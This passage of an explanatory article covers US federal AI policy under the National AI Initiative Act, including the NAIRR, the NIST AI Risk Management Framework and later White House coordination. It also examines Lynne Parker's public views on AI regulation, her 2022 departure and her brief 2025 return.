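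Scale was probably a bigger problem. A small facility could train students and support modest projects, but it would not give university researchers as much computing power as the companies building the largest models. The Act authorised no sum specifically for the NAIRR, but it directed NSF to ensure "adequate access" to research infrastructure, which could include new computing resources or commercial cloud services. NSF could therefore start without another law, although the NAIRR would compete with its other AI programmes for money.

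NSF was still building the system in 2026. Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reported on 2 September that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin would jointly run a new operations centre for it. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, wrote that the centre is supposed to help NSF widen researchers' access to computing power. The project has continued through two changes of president since Congress asked for a plan.

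### Outside advice and research institutes

The National AI Advisory Committee was meant to give the president and the NAIIO a view from outside government. Its members had to come from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. Congress gave it 13 subjects to consider, including American competitiveness, job losses and legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law. Another was progress towards artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

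The Act also required a subcommittee on law enforcement to advise the president on matters such as data security and bias in police use of facial recognition. This addressed the harms of AI more directly than the OMB guidance had, but the committee could only advise. Parker's office supported the committee, but the commerce secretary chose its members.

The first research institutes, which the White House and NSF announced in 2020, were already under way when the Act passed. Their subjects included precision agriculture and extreme weather. Under the Act, awards last five years and are renewable, applicants compete through expert review, and all the money stays in the United States. An institute can work on one sector, such as health or farming, or on a problem common to many AI systems. Institutes that focus on a sector must examine the ethical, safety and security implications of using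 AI there.

By August 2022, investment in the institutes had reached $360 million, and they covered 40 states and the District of Columbia. NSF's partners included the Agriculture Department's research agency, the Department of Homeland Security, Google, Amazon, Intel and Accenture. Parker told Federal News Network that the institutes were "very good at advancing competitiveness" because they brought together experts and students from many disciplines. The figures for investment and geographic reach do not measure the quality of the research, which would have been difficult to judge so early.

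### The AI Risk Management Framework

In 2019 Parker had noted that there was no agreed standard for recognising trustworthy AI. The Act directed NIST to help address this by developing a voluntary framework. According to the U.S. Code, the framework had to define the qualities that make a system trustworthy, such as safety, privacy, fairness and explainability, in terms that apply across all sectors. It also had to include case studies and set out methods for building such systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. NIST could not use the framework to require anyone to buy or use a particular product.

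The Act named NSF and the Energy Department as NIST's collaborators on the framework but gave the NAIIO no specific part, so any influence Parker had on it probably came through her general coordinating role. NIST published the first version in January 2023, a few weeks after the deadline and five months after she left.

Although the framework is generally voluntary, the Act requires the energy secretary to review the department's policies on AI risk and, where necessary, issue new ones consistent with the framework. In May 2026 Representative Ted Lieu proposed a broader requirement in the U.S. House of Representatives bill *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026).

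### Who coordinates AI policy now

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* still requires the NAIIO, but the White House has moved much of the coordination elsewhere. Trump's January 2025 order assigned the writing of an AI action plan to his advisers on science and technology, AI and crypto, and national security, and did not mention the NAIIO. The omission suggests that the White House no longer saw the office as the main coordinator, though it doesn't show that the office had closed.

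For much of 2026 the coordinator was Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of what Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force", a new task force to coordinate federal AI work. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

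*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a group split between officials who favour some oversight of AI companies and others who fear that new rules would slow the companies down. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's outside science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Stephen Miller succeeded Wiles on 9 November (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). The task force has 120 days, which takes it to February 2027, almost four years before the legal requirement for the NAIIO ends.

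## Parker's public views on regulation and the 2022 departure

In November 2021, ten months into Biden's presidency, Parker was the final speaker at a Fortune conference on AI in Boston, where she discussed how the United States might regulate the technology. She discussed it again after leaving the White House in August 2022, at a public event that October and in testimony to the Senate in May 2023. Her emphasis shifted between these occasions.

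### Regulation as a source of trust

Reilly (2021), in *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation*, quoted her Boston remarks at length. Asked whether the country needed a vision for AI regulation similar to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, she argued roughly as follows:

1. A patchwork of regulatory approaches does not help innovation.
2. People will not be able to use AI if they do not trust it.
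3. Trust can come partly from governance, which may include regulation.
4. The right regulation can therefore "actually spur innovation".

She added that democracies should regulate AI consistently with one another, and she called the EU's AI Act "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider". The European Commission had proposed the act that April, and it was still a draft. It would ban a few uses of AI, place strict requirements on high-risk ones such as software for screening job applicants, and leave most others largely unregulated.

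The second step is too strong in general, because people use plenty of technology they distrust. It is more plausible for a hospital or a bank, which may refuse to buy a system until someone can vouch for it. The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "right". A rule can reassure customers and still cost small firms more than they can afford, and Parker gave no test for telling a helpful rule from a harmful one.

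The first step in Parker's argument could support quite different policies. She used it to argue for regulating more coherently, but someone who wanted hardly any regulation could use it too. OMB had made the same complaint about state laws a year earlier.

Fortune's headline went further than Parker did. Her word "consider" does not mean that the administration would model its own approach on Europe's, and nothing in her quoted answer commits it to a European-style law. Reilly also wrote that Parker had said a GDPR-like vision was "a must", but those are his words, outside the quotation marks. They deserve little weight because the article also wrongly dates her promotion to director of the NAIIO to the Biden administration, when Trump's OSTP had appointed her. The engineering society ASME repeated the stronger reading in *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's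 AI Priorities*, which said Parker "shared how the U.S. can follow the EU's approach".

### When an explanation is needed

Parker also treated explainability, or people's ability to understand how an AI system reaches its results, as a question of trust. She said she needed to know if a system was making decisions "based on some crazy reasoning". But she did not think every system had to be explainable. Doctors do not fully understand how all drugs work, she said, and "we just know that, empirically, they work". She thought a deep explanation might be unnecessary where no one's life or civil rights were at risk.

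The comparison with drugs is useful, but it doesn't quite support the line she drew. Doctors accept some medicines they cannot explain, even when lives are at stake, because trials have shown that they work. On that reasoning, good testing might sometimes replace explanation even for high-risk AI. The comparison is also weak in the cases she cared about most. A trial can show that a drug helps most patients, but someone refused a bank loan wants to know the reason in order to challenge the decision, and the system's average accuracy doesn't provide it.

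Parker acknowledged that many applications involve a choice between an accurate system that people do not fully understand and a more understandable one that performs less well. She hoped research would remove this trade-off. Until then, her approach would leave regulators to decide which uses were risky enough to justify giving up some accuracy.

### China's data advantage

Parker said that China had the advantage of "massive amounts of data", and she objected to authoritarian governments using AI to repress people and suppress opinions. In response, she proposed that democracies work together using privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn from data without exposing the individuals in it.

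Hospitals in several allied countries might want to train a model to detect a rare cancer, but privacy laws may stop them from pooling their patients' records. With one technique, federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records, which never leave the hospital, and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes from all the hospitals and returns an improved model, and the process repeats.

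This would let democracies make better use of the data they already hold and make their privacy laws less of a handicap. It would not give them data they never collected. The shared changes can also reveal something about the underlying records, and adding random noise, the usual protection, tends to make the model less accurate. The hospitals would still need their governments to agree on terms.

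Parker had less to say about AI in cyberattacks. She noted that China deliberately combines civilian and military technology, and said the United States should keep to the principles its defence, civilian and intelligence agencies had adopted, which restrain only the United States.

### One law or many regulators

On 6 October 2022, about two months after leaving, Parker spoke at an event organised by Nextgov. Rascon reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that Parker wanted agencies to consider "what kind of regulation is needed" in the fields they already oversaw. Parker said uses of AI differed so much that "an overarching approach that tries to treat all AI the same" would not work.

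This is compatible with her praise for a comprehensive European law, because the EU's draft based its requirements on the risk of each use and did not treat all AI the same. It is harder to reconcile with her warning about a patchwork of inconsistent rules, which could result if the aviation, medical and banking regulators each write their own. In Boston she did not say whether she meant differences between countries, states or agencies. Her emphasis on cooperation among democracies suggests she meant countries, in which case there is no contradiction.

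Her Senate testimony suggests how she might have combined the two ideas, although it concerned the government's own use of AI rather than the regulation of companies. In *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*, Parker (2023) told senators that a lack of "overarching guidance" was slowing agencies' responsible adoption of AI. She wanted Congress to require every agency to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which was voluntary. All agencies would start with the same risk assessment and then add safeguards where a use needed them. A chatbot that answers routine questions would need less oversight than software that affects someone's access to benefits.

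She also recommended that each agency appoint a chief AI officer and publish an AI strategy, updated perhaps every three years. A council of these officers, led jointly by OMB and the NAIIO, would coordinate their work. Parker pointed out that no existing body was responsible for leading agencies in their practical use of AI. The proposal would have combined the NAIIO's expertise with OMB's power over agencies, which the NAIIO had lacked when she ran it.

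| Date | Parker's position | What she favoured | Whose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | NAIIO director under Biden | Consistent rules among democracies; considering the EU's approach | Mainly companies' |
| October 2022 | Back at the University of Tennessee | Regulation by each agency in its own field | Mainly companies' |
| May 2023 | University of Tennessee | A common risk framework, chief AI officers and a council | The government's |

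Parker's October 2022 position is the closest to the OMB guidance, which also left AI to existing regulators. But OMB had urged those regulators to avoid new rules where they could, while Parker wanted them to "get more involved". In her November 2021 remarks, she shared OMB's concern for public trust and its dislike of inconsistent rules, but she stressed that regulation could help innovation, while OMB mostly treated it as a possible obstacle.

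It's hard to know how much of this was a change of mind, because in office she spoke for whichever administration she served. In June 2019, under Trump, her slides for *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019) quoted Kratsios on the country's "free market approach to scientific discovery", and in Boston she explained what "this administration" believed about democracy and technology. Her later statements are better evidence of her own views, since she described the sector-by-sector approach as her opinion and her testimony includes a note that the views in it are hers alone.

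Some regulators moved in the direction Parker had suggested, though there is no sign that she prompted them. According to Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer finance and employment regulators and the Justice Department's civil rights division said in April 2023 that they would use existing laws to fight bias in automated systems.

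### What Trump and Biden had in common

Parker presented AI as an area of broad political agreement. In Boston she said that most AI legislation passed with bipartisan support. She added that some politicians worried more about harm and others about losing the benefits of innovation, but people on all sides saw the need to balance the two. If she was right, the Trump and Biden administrations should have agreed on AI more than they differed.

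The record supports her on research and the government's own use of AI. Biden kept Parker, her office and the research plan. Agencies also kept carrying out Trump's Executive Order 13960, and Parker testified that 20 departments and agencies had listed their uses of AI, as the order required, by 10 May 2023. The law firm Mintz (2023) found "remarkable bipartisan continuity" in how every administration since 2016 had committed to a national AI strategy. That is a fairly weak test, however, because two governments can both want a strategy and disagree about what should be in it.

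The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a harder case for her. OSTP published it in October 2022, two days before Parker spoke at the Nextgov event, and organised it around five protections for the public:

- safe and effective systems
- protection against discrimination by algorithms
- data privacy
- notice that a system is in use, and an explanation of how it contributes to an outcome
- a human alternative, where appropriate, and a person who can fix problems

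Several of these overlap with OMB's principles on safety, fairness and disclosure. But OMB was telling regulators how to avoid holding AI back, while OSTP was describing what people should be able to expect from AI systems that affect their lives. OSTP also tied the Blueprint to an order on racial equity that Biden had signed on his first day in office.

It is unclear whether Parker had any part in the Blueprint. It appeared less than two months after she left, so OSTP must have done much of the work while she was there. But OSTP had six policy teams, and at least one besides hers dealt with technology and society. She discussed the document at the October event but did not claim any credit for it in the remarks Rascon quoted.

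Parker conceded that the Blueprint had no legal "teeth" but expected a "ripple effect", because the White House could influence companies and agencies by suggesting what they should do. In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) looked for that effect in the public records of 15 federal departments, starting a year after publication. Only five had mentioned the Blueprint by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but much of that had begun earlier or had another cause. The Treasury, for example, appointed an official responsible for AI in December 2022 to comply with Trump's Executive Order 13960.

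The researchers judged the Blueprint's effect on departments to be "limited to non-existent". They acknowledged that public records may understate the effect, because officials who follow voluntary advice have no reason to cite it. They did not study companies, so half of Parker's prediction remains untested. Even so, their findings lend some support to her view of the two administrations, because two years into Biden's term some departments were still acting on instructions that Trump had signed.

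The differences grew after Parker left, when Biden issued the October 2023 order that Trump later revoked, but that is weak evidence about Trump's first term, the one she worked in. On balance, her view holds for research, the workforce and the government's own use of AI up to 2022. It is weaker on regulating companies, where the two administrations had different priorities even though neither had passed binding rules for AI as a whole.

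### Leaving the White House

Parker announced her departure on LinkedIn on a Monday in August 2022 and left the same week. In the passages FedScoop quoted, she gave no reason for leaving. She wrote that her goal had always been to advance AI policy for the benefit of the American people "and indeed our world", and that she was proud of what she and her colleagues had accomplished "over three Administrations".

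OSTP said Parker was leaving because her loan from the University of Tennessee was ending after four years, and that she would be back in time for the new academic year. The law generally limits such loans to four years, so a political motive isn't needed to explain her departure. The loan had also limited her authority as a manager. Under federal guidance quoted by the Congressional Research Service, people on these loans may lead projects and assign work but may not carry out staff appraisals or disciplinary action.

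Parker returned to the University of Tennessee as a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. By May 2023 she was also an associate vice chancellor and director of the university's AI for Tennessee Initiative.

In her exit interview with Federal News Network, Parker said the "bottom line" was that agencies had built up their capacity in AI and made it a higher priority. She wanted that to continue through education and training, because "the key determinant to global competitiveness comes back to our people". She saw progress on all seven of the original research strategies but thought each still had open questions.

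### Eight months without a director

The White House had no successor ready, and the NAIIO still had no director the following spring. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (2023), the outside panel created by the 2020 Act, urged the White House to fill the post immediately. The vacancy coincided with a sharp rise in public interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

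The vacancy worsened an existing staff shortage. For most of its existence, the NAIIO had the equivalent of three full-time employees, all on loan from other agencies, and nine advisers in total. The committee asked for at least six permanent full-time staff. The Congressional Research Service also found that the president's fiscal 2023 budget request did not include the yearly estimate of the office's costs.

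The White House filled Parker's two roles separately. In early 2023 Mark Latonero, a policy adviser on loan from NIST, became the NAIIO's deputy director, a new position (MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Mark Latonero for New Role at National AI Initiative Office*). Deirdre Mulligan, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, took over as deputy chief technology officer. She said she wanted to advance the privacy and equity priorities in the Blueprint (FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*). This suggests the Blueprint had more influence inside OSTP than in the departments.

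The NAIIO had a director again by 2 October 2023, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (2023) listed Wade Shen in the post. An archived White House page later lists Mulligan as director. Karen Kornbluh, a former ambassador, was the last director under Biden and served until January 2025, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*.

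### A brief return

Parker had retired by the time Trump won a second term. In December 2024 he chose her as counsellor to OSTP's director and executive director of the president's council of outside science advisers, according to Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024). She returned to OSTP in January 2025 and became its principal deputy director. That summer, soon after the administration released its AI Action Plan, she announced she was leaving again. MeriTalk quoted her as saying that she had returned with one goal, to help the office "hit the ground running", and was going back to retirement in Tennessee.
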